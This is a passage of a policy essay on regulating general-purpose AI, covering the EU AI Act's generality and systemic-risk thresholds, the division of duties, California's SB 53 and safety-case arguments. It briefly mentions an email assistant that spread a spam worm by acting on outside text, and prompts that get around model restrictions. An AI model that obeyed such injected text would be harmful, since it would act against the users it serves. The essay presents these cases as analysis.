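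A model also has more of the context when it does more of the job. In the phishing example, the criminal asks only for an email. If he uses an AI agent to build a fake login page, send the messages and collect the passwords, the evidence of fraud is in the agent's instructions and files. He can hide it by dividing the work among several accounts, but then he loses much of the convenience of using an agent.

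Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think it is much easier to detect misuse afterwards than to build safety into the model, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account together. For a chatbot, the provider is usually best able to do this. The company that made a model can therefore be responsible for safeguards outside the model.

### Why rules on models stay shallow

The fullest scholarly version of the argument appears in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026), by three academics and a Microsoft researcher. The paper compares general-purpose AI with systems trained for one task and finds four differences that matter to regulators.

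One is the variety of uses. Most task-specific systems help people make decisions, such as those about hiring, credit or housing, so they raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency. A single law can cover them, as Colorado's 2024 act tried to do. The applications of general-purpose models have no such common purpose. They share mostly technical features, such as the size of the model, which are a poor guide to any particular harm. Wang and colleagues therefore expect rules on the models to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A rule that covers both writing bedtime stories and hiring has to leave out the details that make hiring dangerous.

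General-purpose models are also harder to evaluate. The developer of a task-specific system can hold back some data with known answers and measure how often the system gets them right. The test has a clear target, it covers the intended use, and other people can repeat it. Developers train a language model to predict words, so testers measure general abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues think the link between those scores and performance in real work is often weak. Customers can also change a model's behaviour by giving it instructions or by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. Wang and colleagues therefore criticise S.B. 1047, a vetoed Californian bill that would have made developers assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm.

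General-purpose AI also raises legal problems that were rare with earlier systems, including defamation, voice-cloning fraud and help with weapons. Each has its own body of law and experts. A copyright specialist has little to contribute on pathogens, and a single AI law might leave out what the experts in each field know.

Finally, the developer of a task-specific system often works with the customer and knows what the system is for, whereas the developer of a general model may never hear of most of its uses. American product law has a rule for suppliers of components, but that rule depends on being able to tell the component from the finished product. After fine-tuning, there may be no clear boundary between the original supplier's work and the customer's.

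Wang and colleagues do not conclude that the original developers, which are few and powerful and keep control over core parts of the systems they release, should be exempt. Their conclusion is about how to write the rules, and they draw three recommendations from it.

Regulators should generally aim rules at uses and consequences, because rules about a technique encourage people to switch techniques. European rules on genetically modified crops covered recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer.

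Wang and colleagues would allow technical criteria only as a last resort, when rules about uses are demonstrably impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. One example is a requirement that image generators block sexual images of real people, because such images cause immediate harm and are hard to remove.

Finally, regulators should look at the whole "risk chain", the sequence of steps from an intention to a harm. For a biological weapon, somebody has to form the intention, develop an idea, turn it into genetic data, make a live organism, grow and test it, and release it. At each step, regulators should identify what currently stops people, which laws rely on that obstacle, and whether AI weakens the obstacle. When a chatbot can explain the science, a law that controls access to dangerous materials may still work,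 but removing methods from published papers may not.

This last proposal gives regulators more options than choosing between regulating models and regulating applications. But it also makes model testing more important, because regulators need to know what the best models can do to tell which obstacles AI has weakened. Wang and colleagues also accept that the risk of catastrophe calls for some rules on the technology itself, so even their version of the argument allows for rules on the most capable models.

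### One model in three products

Wang and colleagues say that children's stories, hiring and legal drafting raise different concerns. Suppose three firms each build a product for one of these uses on the same model. The table shows how little the firms' assessments would have in common.

| | Children's stories | Screening job applicants | Drafting legal documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may be harmed** | Children, and authors whose work the model copies | Applicants | Clients and the other side in a dispute |
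| **Main hazards** | Unsuitable content, copied characters | Discrimination, rejection without a reason | Invented cases, leaked client secrets |
| **A useful test** | Editors try to steer stories towards unsuitable topics | Compare matched applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or ethnicity | Look up every case cited in a sample of drafts |
| **A useful safeguard** | A content filter | A recruiter who reads the original application | A lawyer who checks each draft before filing it |

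Some of these hazards have a common source. A language model that makes things up can do so in all three products. This is usually what the customer wants in a story, but it can be disastrous in a legal brief. Boine and Rolnick describe lawyers who used fake case law that a chatbot had created. Bias carries over in the same way. Boine and Rolnick cite research which found that ChatGPT tended to make doctors men and nurses women when translating from languages with gender-neutral pronouns. This bias might add a stereotype to a story, but in recruitment it might affect who gets an interview.

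Invented figures can help separate the model's contribution to the risk from the product's. Suppose that each firm produces 100,000 documents a year and the model puts a false detail in 1% of them, or 1,000 per firm. The story publisher can ignore most of these errors. If recruiters catch 90% of them by reading the original applications, they will still judge 100 applicants on false information. If lawyers catch 99%, ten faulty documents will get through.

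Now suppose that the model's developer halves the error rate. The numbers fall to 50 applicants and five legal documents, and neither firm has had to do anything. If the recruitment firm instead improves its own checks so that they catch 95% of errors, it also gets down to 50, but the lawyers gain nothing. The expected harm from each product is roughly

number of documents × error rate × share of errors that people miss × damage per missed error.

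Of these four factors, only the error rate comes mainly from the model, and even that can change when a customer fine-tunes the model. A regulator could not tell whether a product was dangerous from the error rate alone, so the critics are right that a model has no single risk level. The error rate is still worth measuring and reducing in the model itself, because it affects the risk of every product built on it.

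### Where rules on applications fall short

Deployers often cannot inspect or repair the model they use. Mozilla's brief describes a hypothetical company, A, that asks job applicants for writing samples and uses a model from company B to summarise them. A accesses the model over the internet and fine-tunes it on samples from earlier applicants. If A alone had to comply with the high-risk rules, it would have to document the model's training data and design, which it has never seen and which may be B's trade secrets. B could not comply alone either, because it does not know what A is doing with the model and so cannot test that use properly or plan how people should supervise it.

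Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, gives the example of a model that sometimes reveals personal data from its training set. The developer can change the training or add a filter, but a customer can do much less to fix the problem. Customers can do more if the model is open and they have the skill and money to examine and alter its parameters.

Another weakness is that separate assessments can miss a shared fault. If 500 employers use the same model to screen applicants, each may find a slight bias and decide it is tolerable. An applicant whom the model underrates could then do badly with all 500, which no single employer's test would reveal. Even if every employer noticed the problem, it would be wasteful for 500 firms to work around a fault that one developer could correct. Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* argues that some risks depend on the use,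 while others "can best — or only — be addressed upstream" by the developer.

Some harms also occur without a deployer. Boine and Rolnick describe ChatGPT's false claim that an American radio host had embezzled money, and a man who planned to kill the Queen of England in 2021 with encouragement from a Replika companion chatbot. Neither case involved an employer or hospital that had chosen a sensitive use and could have supervised it. Home users do not count as deployers, so only the provider has duties.

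Supporters of use-based rules can reply that a public chatbot is itself an application, which regulators can assess like any other. That is true, but the chatbot's purpose is hardly narrower than the model's, so regulators would still have to assess a product that people use for almost anything.

### Dividing the duties

In 2022, Mozilla proposed a middle position in which each duty would go to whoever could best meet it. In its example, B would manage the risks of the model's design and training, put the system through the formal compliance assessment, and give A the information it needs. A would test the system in conditions close to real recruitment and make sure people supervised it.

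Teichmann offers four principles for assigning duties: who controls that part of the system, who can foresee the harm, who benefits, and who is able to act. For many duties, they lead to the same answer. The developer controls the training data and has the expertise to change the model, while the employer knows the applicants and decides whether a recruiter reads each summary. The principle of benefit is less useful for assigning a particular duty, because both companies profit, but it is a reason why neither should escape all duties.

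The AI Act now divides duties similarly, though not exactly as Mozilla wanted. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models to give firms that build on those models enough information to understand their capabilities and limitations. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The firm that chooses a high-risk use takes on most of the remaining duties. If a firm changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 25* makes that firm the provider of the high-risk system. The firm must then get the system through the formal assessment, which Mozilla would have left to the original provider.

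The original provider must cooperate. Under amendments made in 2026, this includes, where relevant, providing adequate technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and allowing targeted access for testing. The provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Deployers of high-risk systems have their own obligations. They must follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight and keep logs for at least six months, as Teichmann explains. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

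This division works best when somebody builds a product for a known purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that a system can move into a higher risk category when people apply it to something new. An employer might buy a general assistant to summarise meetings, and a manager might later paste in job applications and ask which candidates look strongest. Nobody has altered the software, and its provider may never find out. Unless the provider clearly excluded recruitment, regulators may treat it as an intended purpose and hold the provider to the high-risk rules. If the provider did exclude it, those duties may fall on the employer, perhaps without the employer realising that it has become a provider.

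## The argument that generality itself calls for stricter rules

A manager can paste job applications into a meeting assistant only because nobody limited the underlying model to meetings. Supporters of stricter rules think cases like this are a reason to regulate the model as well as the products built on it. They argue that if nobody can predict how people will use a model, regulators should act before those uses appear.

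Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues made this case in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, a policy brief published in April 2023, while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act. They objected that the Commission's first draft tied its strict duties to intended purpose, which effectively exempted the developers of general-purpose AI. More than 50 people and organisations signed the brief, according to the AI Now Institute, an American research institute whose leaders helped to write it.

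### Why breadth might be a warning sign

Some faults in a general-purpose model carry over into every product built on it. Gebru and colleagues mention hate speech, biased views learned from the training data, and private details the model has memorised, such as phone numbers and medical documents. They argue that these harms will occur however a customer adapts the model, and that only changes to the model itself can address them. That claim is too strong, because customers can filter phone numbers out of the output, though some won't.

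Gebru and colleagues also argue that a wide range of uses makes a model riskier, because nobody can list every use of a malleable model and rate the risk of each. They reject the reply that such a model is less risky because it has no particular connection with any dangerous use. They conclude that regulators and developers should look for the model's faults before those uses appear. Looking for faults early partly answers the industry's complaint about testing for purposes that nobody has chosen yet. A developer can check whether a model repeats medical records from its training data without knowing who will use it, but can't check in the same way whether the model is accurate enough for an unknown job. Gebru and colleagues accept that it is difficult to ensure that such a model works in every possible use.

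Their third concern is that firms building on the model depend on its developer. These firms have to accept a model they usually cannot inspect, and they may also rely on the developer's cloud computers.

Broad training can also produce abilities that developers did not aim for, such as translation in a model trained only to predict words. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release.

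Two of these four concerns, unforeseen uses and unrequested abilities, come from breadth itself. The other two come mainly from reach, which narrow software can also have.

Sharing a model can make failures happen together, even if their average number stays the same. Suppose that 1,000 products each run on a separate model, and that each model has an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. About ten products will fail in a typical year, and more than 30 will almost never fail in the same year. Now suppose that all 1,000 run on one model with the same 1% chance. The long-run average is still ten failures a year, but no products fail in about 99 years out of 100, and all of them fail in the remaining year.

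The shared model might also be more reliable. Its developer can afford more testing than 1,000 small firms, and if that testing cuts the chance of failure to 0.1%, the average falls to one failed product a year, but all 1,000 can still fail at once. Sharing a model can therefore reduce the average harm while making the worst case more likely. A regulator concerned with large-scale harm might for this reason want stricter rules even for a model that is more reliable than its rivals.

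### What counts as general under the Act

The European Commission's text of Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. Other companies must also be able to integrate it into a variety of systems. The definition applies however the provider sells the model, but it excludes models still in research, development or prototyping that have not reached the market.

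*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses three recitals that explain this definition. Recital 97 bases the definition on how a model functions, particularly its generality. Recital 98 offers a shortcut, under which a model should be regarded as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting parts of the data, so nobody has to label the data by hand. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example, because they can produce many kinds of content.

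None of this settles how many tasks make a wide range. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) conclude that a precise list of tasks is not feasible, and use an indirect test instead. A model is probably general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- Its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers.
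- It can generate language, as text or audio, or it can generate images or video from text.

The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft guidelines had set the compute threshold at 10²². The Commission raised it after deciding that some of its reference models were unrepresentative because academics and non-profits had trained them only for research.

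A model can meet both conditions and still not be general. The Commission gives the example of a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train and generates text, but can only transcribe speech. It also applies this to models that can only read text aloud or compose songs. Chess and weather models with the same training compute fail the second condition. Conversely, a model below the threshold counts as general if it can do a wide range of tasks well.

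These exclusions make the Act narrower than Gebru and colleagues wanted. They preferred a definition from the Council, which represents the member states. It listed speech recognition and translation as general functions. They also wanted to cover facial recognition, as well as statistical models adaptable for predicting patients' health risks or allocating welfare benefits. The Act's definition depends mainly on a model's breadth of ability. A facial recognition model can have many uses, from unlocking phones to identifying suspects, but it has a narrow range of abilities.

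### Counting the operations

For some large "dense" language models, meaning those that use every parameter for every token, the Commission accepts a simple estimate of training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

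One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²².

This model's compute is a quarter below the threshold. The Commission allows a 30% error in estimates, but even 30% more compute would put the model at about 9.8 × 10²², still just under it.

Another of its examples has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10²³. The smaller model is therefore above the threshold and the larger one below it. The shortcut in Recital 98 gives the opposite result, because only the larger model has at least a billion parameters. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company whose model is near the threshold would be wise to look at what the model can do.

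The table classifies three invented models.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Office assistant that writes, translates and programs** | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | General-purpose |
| **Transcriber for court hearings** | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | Not general-purpose, because it only transcribes |
| **Model behind a leading chatbot** | 400 billion | 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | General-purpose, and above the separate threshold for systemic risk |

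A customer who fine-tunes the office assistant will rarely become the provider of a new model. According to the European Commission's FAQ, that happens only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For the office assistant, that means more than 2.4 × 10²³ operations, enough to train several of the Commission's reference models from scratch. The original provider therefore usually keeps the duties for the underlying model, as Gebru and colleagues wanted.

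Training compute is a poorer guide to ability when a developer uses distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. The Commission lets the developer leave the large model's training compute out of the small model's total, so the small model can be much more capable than that total suggests.

### Measuring generality itself

The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and may use benchmarks (standard tests) in future. While the Commission was drafting the guidelines, its AI Office considered benchmarks "too immature" to classify models reliably, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran.

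Burden and colleagues propose a way to measure generality from test results. They start with 14 mental abilities, drawn from research on human and artificial intelligence, and select the four that they consider most relevant:

- attention and search, such as finding the one relevant clause in a long contract
- comprehension and expression, such as understanding a story and retelling it
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, such as working out a rule from examples
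- quantitative and logical reasoning, such as solving a problem about probabilities

The method scores a model by the difficulty of the questions it can answer, not by its average mark across existing tests, because 80% on an easy test shows less ability than 80% on a hard one. It uses more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model rates how much of each ability every question demands, following written criteria that human reviewers have checked. To measure reasoning at level 3, for example, testers take the questions that demand level 3 reasoning and discard any that demand a higher level of another ability. The tested model's score for reasoning is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly.

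Burden and colleagues also want to calibrate the levels against people, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question. At level 5, testers would need about 100,000 people to expect one correct answer, so they would have to estimate the hardest levels from results on easier ones.

The four scores then need combining, and the method of averaging can change the result. Suppose that a model scores 0.9 in three domains and 0.1 in reasoning, on an invented scale from 0 to 1. There are three common averages:

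- The arithmetic mean is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.70.
- The geometric mean is the fourth root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.52.
- The harmonic mean is 4 ÷ (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.1) = 0.30.

With a pass mark of 0.6, the model counts as general only under the arithmetic mean. A second model that scores 0.6 in every domain passes under all three averages. The arithmetic mean ranks the first, uneven model as more general, while the other two averages rank it as less general.

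Burden and colleagues suggest the geometric or harmonic mean for regulators who want to be cautious about calling a model general. But applying the label less readily can weaken protection against harm. The uneven model might be excellent at writing fraudulent emails, yet its poor reasoning would exempt its provider from the duties that come with the label. A provider might even leave one ability weak to avoid those duties. Burden and colleagues also consider counting a model as general if it passes in three of the four domains, which would include the uneven model.

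The choice of average made little difference for the 15 language models that Burden and colleagues examined, all from 2025 or earlier. No model's three averages differed by more than 0.14, on a scale where the best model scored above 5. The pass mark mattered much more. At a pass mark of 4.0, which they use as their main illustration, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 passes with an arithmetic mean of 4.13. OpenAI's GPT-4o narrowly fails with 3.90, although they mention it as a model that people would intuitively call general.

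Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, scores 3.73 and fails too. Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, so its training compute was at least 3.6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, well above the threshold at which the Act presumes that a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. A regulator who combined the two methods could find the same model too narrow to be general-purpose and powerful enough to be a systemic risk. Lowering the pass mark to 3.5 would solve this, but Burden and colleagues warn that a mark around that level may let through models that few people would consider general. They leave the final choice to the authorities and recommend reviewing it regularly.

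### From generality to systemic risk

The strictest rules apply only to general-purpose models that present systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that depend on the model.

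The Commission does not tie the definition to a fixed level of ability, so the standard changes as the technology advances. A model that was among the most advanced in 2025 may be ordinary two years later.

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways for a model to enter this category. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations, 100 times the threshold for generality. Training the invented office assistant took about a fourteenth of 10²⁵ operations, while training the chatbot's model took almost five times 10²⁵.

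A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that its model will reach it, which may be before training ends. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, for instance because it is much less capable than its compute suggests, but must supply the evidence. It cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with high-impact capabilities still poses systemic risks with safeguards in place, although they help the provider meet its duty to reduce those risks. The easiest way to avoid the classification is therefore close to an inability argument, since the provider has to show what the model cannot do.

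Under the second route, the Commission designates a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. It can designate a model below the compute threshold if the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to consider the model's size, training data, compute, types of input and output, and number of users. The Commission must also consider test results on how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomously it works and what tools it can use. The Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, which matters for models that run AI agents.

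### How reach counts

Under Annex XIII, the Commission presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the market if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission must also consider the number of registered end-users, but there is no set threshold for them.

Suppose the office assistant has 12,000 business customers in the EU. The Commission must presume a high impact on the market, but this doesn't automatically make the model a systemic risk, because reach is only one of the criteria. The provider could also point to Article 3(65), under which the risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, which its assistant doesn't have.

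The Commission has a good reply, because Recital 111 of the AI Act treats a significant market impact from reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. The Commission has also said that systemic risks can come from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact". On this reading, a mediocre model can qualify as a systemic risk if enough businesses depend on it. The Joint Research Centre commissioned a separate study on reach as a criterion for systemic risk.

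A narrow model cannot enter the category, however widely it is used. BlackRock's Aladdin would stay outside these rules unless it relied on a general-purpose model, even though a fault in it could affect trillions of dollars. The same is true of an X-ray model used in every hospital, though it would have to meet the separate rules for high-risk systems. Wide dependence was one of the reasons for regulating general-purpose models, but this part of the Act addresses it only when the model is also broad.

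### Duties and enforcement

Every provider of a general-purpose model has duties that are mostly about disclosure. It must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. If the model also has systemic risk, the provider must test it, including by simulating attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

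These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise anyone for breaking them in the first year. They became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Bertuzzi reports in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Since then, the Commission has been able to:

- demand information from providers
- evaluate models itself
- require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw its model from the market
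- fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice or in another way. A company that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office about the provider. A recruitment firm could do this if it cannot get the documentation it needs.

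### California's version

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) also begins with generality. It covers "foundation models", which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model counts as a "frontier model" if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. The invented chatbot model, at 4.8 × 10²⁵, would count as a systemic risk in Europe but not as a frontier model in California.

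SB 53 also limits its heaviest duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, but it indicates which companies can afford the work. The law would not cover a chess program, however much compute its developer used, because the program can't perform a wide range of tasks.

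### Generality as a gate

Both laws use generality to decide which models to examine and rely mainly on other features to decide how strict to be. In Europe, a broad but weak model carries disclosure duties, and the demanding safety duties apply only to models with advanced capabilities or an equivalent impact. The European Commission's *Recital 110* fits this reading because it says that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. It also lists other influences, such as autonomy, access to tools and how easily someone could remove the safeguards. The list includes new combinations of text, images and other media, but not the number of tasks a model can perform.

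Breadth still has some influence once a model is classified as general-purpose. Annex XIII lists the number of tasks a model can do among the criteria for systemic risk, and Recital 111 says that the thresholds for systemic risk should be strong predictors of generality as well as capability. Generality and capability are also hard to separate because training compute is used for both the general-purpose and the systemic-risk thresholds, and a larger model trained on more data can usually do more kinds of task and do each of them better. But if a general-purpose model is as capable as the most advanced models, its provider cannot avoid the systemic-risk category by showing that the model is only moderately broad.

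Generality is a reasonable criterion for deciding which models to regulate under a law that otherwise depends on intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no particular purpose, so regulators need another reason to examine it before somebody chooses a use. If they include a broad model that turns out to be harmless, the result is mostly extra paperwork.

Leaving out a dangerous narrow model could do much more harm. Recital 110 includes help with biological weapons and cyberattacks among the systemic risks, and a model could give either kind of help without having broad abilities. A specialised biological model might be dangerous and still fail the test of generality. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, but the Commission can apply that criterion only to a model that is already general-purpose.

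## The argument that no safety case can cover an open range of uses

A law can require the provider of a general-purpose model to test it and reduce its risks, but some safety engineers doubt that any amount of testing could show such a model to be safe. A safety case argues that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting, and a model that people can use for almost anything has neither. Even if the model were harmless, its provider would struggle to show this without knowing how people would use it.

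### Where a self-driving car may drive

Developers of self-driving cars have a smaller version of the same problem. They cannot show that a car drives safely everywhere, so they limit it to an operational design domain, a set of conditions such as road layout, speed limits and weather. A developer might choose motorways in dry weather and then test the car thoroughly in those conditions.

The car must also detect when it is leaving its domain, such as when snow starts to fall, and respond safely by pulling over or handing control to a driver. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) reproduces an outline safety case with one claim for a system inside its defined conditions and another for a system that has left them.

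Evidence of safety from one domain may not apply in another. Khlaaf (2023) notes in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in a storm. McDermid and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home it touches frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can use. In the factory it mostly endangers maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

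### One assessment for each use

Khlaaf, writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, proposed operational design domains for general-purpose models too. Most audits of AI systems examined general properties and ignored the conditions of use. Khlaaf argued that general models have too many applications to evaluate risk this way, and that developers and auditors should instead define a domain for each intended use and assess the risks of each separately.

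Aviation regulators already certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and they have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf therefore sees no reason to wait for a way to evaluate a model on every conceivable task.

In this scheme, a domain describes the application, the people involved, the parts of the system where harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected and the organisation's assets. Khlaaf lists 17 areas of application, from conservation to defence, and 19 protected characteristics, such as age and disability. Pairing each area with each characteristic gives 323 combinations. Unlike a firm that builds a recruitment tool, a provider that offers its model for every purpose cannot ignore most of them.

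Khlaaf also stresses that a system can cause harm while doing what its designers wanted. For example, a self-driving car may have to change lanes before a turn, but a separate safety requirement forbids it to cross the line if this would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Engineers can write that rule because they know the car will share the road with others, so they cannot write equivalent rules for a product whose surroundings they do not know.

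The proposal estimates probabilities only very roughly. Khlaaf rates each hazard by its severity and likelihood. In one example, a language model's biased output harms some groups, and Khlaaf rates the likelihood as "occasional", which means anything between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Khlaaf leaves more precise estimates to future research.

The proposal also suits some organizations better than others. A hospital that uses a model to draft discharge letters can describe the letters, the patients and the doctors who will check the drafts. The provider of a public chatbot would have to assess an enormous number of domains, or choose a few and try to prevent every other use.

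### "Safe general-purpose AI" as an oxymoron

In January 2025, 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). A week later, Dobbe (2025) replied in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is "an oxymoron".

Dobbe's reply draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how technology, people and organisations together cause accidents. Its practitioners distinguish safety from reliability. A reliable component does its job consistently, but the job may be harmful. A facial recognition system that never makes a mistake could help a government persecute a minority. An unreliable component can also be part of a safe system. Pilots use weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, but they also receive live measurements and train for sudden changes.

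Dobbe concludes that nobody can call a model safe without considering where people will use it. This is a strong argument against certifying a model as safe for everything. But it counts equally against calling a model unsafe in isolation, so it does not show that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction. The phrase might just be incomplete, as "safe engine" is, because it doesn't say where people will use the model.

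To reach the stronger conclusion, Dobbe relies on what the safety engineer Nancy Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can build, but programmers can keep adding functions until nobody understands the whole program. Leveson thinks the worst problems arise when nobody understands what software should do, or even what it should not do. Dobbe considers large generative models an extreme case, because their developers cannot explain how the models work internally. Companies also build products on models made by others, which puts more distance between the programmers and the people who understand the hospital or factory where the product is used.

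Dobbe's practical advice is more moderate than the word "oxymoron" implies. For many safety-critical jobs, it may be better to build a simpler system that engineers can analyse. The weather example suggests how a general model could be part of a safe system, if trained people have other sources of information and know what to do when the model is wrong. A hospital might be able to arrange this, but someone at home who asks a chatbot about a chest X-ray usually has neither the training nor a second source.

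### The case for specialised systems

El-Mhamdi and colleagues would go further and make specialised software the normal choice. They acknowledge that narrow, repetitive work can bore people and damage their health, but point out that software has no such problem.

The main engineering argument for this view is that programmers manage complicated systems by dividing them into modules, each with a defined job. Other people can then study, attack and replace each module separately. For example, SHA-256 is a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, which computers use to detect changes. Because that is all it does, cryptographers have been able to study it for decades, and programmers now use it almost everywhere.

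A module with one job also needs few permissions. A program that sorts X-rays doesn't need a web browser or a keyboard, so an attacker who takes it over can do only limited damage. A general assistant that answers emails needs access to the inbox and permission to send messages. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite research in which such a system could spread a spam worm because it acted on text from outside.

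They also think general models are easier to attack. Developers train them on very varied data from the web, which makes planted or sensitive material harder to find and remove. A model that accepts long inputs also gives attackers more room to write prompts that get around its restrictions.

A developer can get some of these advantages without a specialised model. Building a general model into a narrow tool, such as one that only drafts discharge letters, gives an attacker fewer ways to reach the model's other abilities. This approach is harder for AI agents, which are useful largely because they can open files, browse the web and send messages.

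Some specialised jobs are also hard to specify. El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that nobody can fully define a good translation or a well-drafted email. A program that only translates therefore shares some of the chatbot's problem, since its testers can check many sentences but have no full definition of success.

### The questions that builders used to ask

Before a police force could use software to predict reoffending, the builders used to have to define reoffending, collect past cases with known outcomes and measure how often the program was wrong. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that this work raised safety questions whether or not the builders were thinking about safety. For example, once the builders had measured the error rate, they could compare it across ethnic groups.

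With a general-purpose model, an officer can type a request for a risk assessment and receive several persuasive paragraphs without anyone having defined the task, found test cases or counted errors. Relins and Birks call this a "structural inversion", in which safety work changes from a necessary part of building a tool to an optional one.

They add that findings about one use of a general model are a poor guide to its other uses. When two police forces use software to predict the same outcome, each can learn from faults the other finds. They can learn much less from each other if one uses a chatbot to summarise witness statements and the other uses it to prioritise emergency calls. The model may also behave differently after the provider updates it, so an earlier assessment may no longer apply.

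Human review is the usual remedy, but officers face the same dilemma as clinicians. Relins and Birks point out that checking a summary properly means redoing the work it was supposed to save. This objection is weaker for tasks where checking is easier than doing. For example, a lawyer can confirm that a cited case exists much faster than she could find a suitable one.

A police force also cannot easily reserve careful checks for important uses, because a supervisor deciding whether a child needs protection may later read a summary that seemed like routine paperwork.

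Relins and Birks want police forces to prefer narrow tools where practical, and to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have suitable methods and evidence for particular police tasks. Their argument is conceptual, not experimental, and it probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of AI. They treat any tool built on a general model as general, however narrow its job. But a force that used one only to copy car registration numbers out of witness statements could test it exactly as it would test purpose-built software, by taking 10,000 statements, having people record the correct numbers and counting the tool's mistakes.

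They also acknowledge that narrow tools have a poor record in criminal justice, where some were biased despite the work that went into them. Their most convincing point is therefore about incentives. The force could still test its registration tool properly, but it has less reason to when the tool appears to work without testing.

### How many tests it would take

Suppose a hospital wants evidence that a tool fails in no more than 1 in 100,000 cases. Testers run n independent cases and find no failures. A tool that sometimes fails may pass a short test by luck, so the testers need to work out which failure rates they can rule out.

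If the true failure rate is p, the tool passes each case with probability 1 − p, and passes all n cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out is the solution to

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

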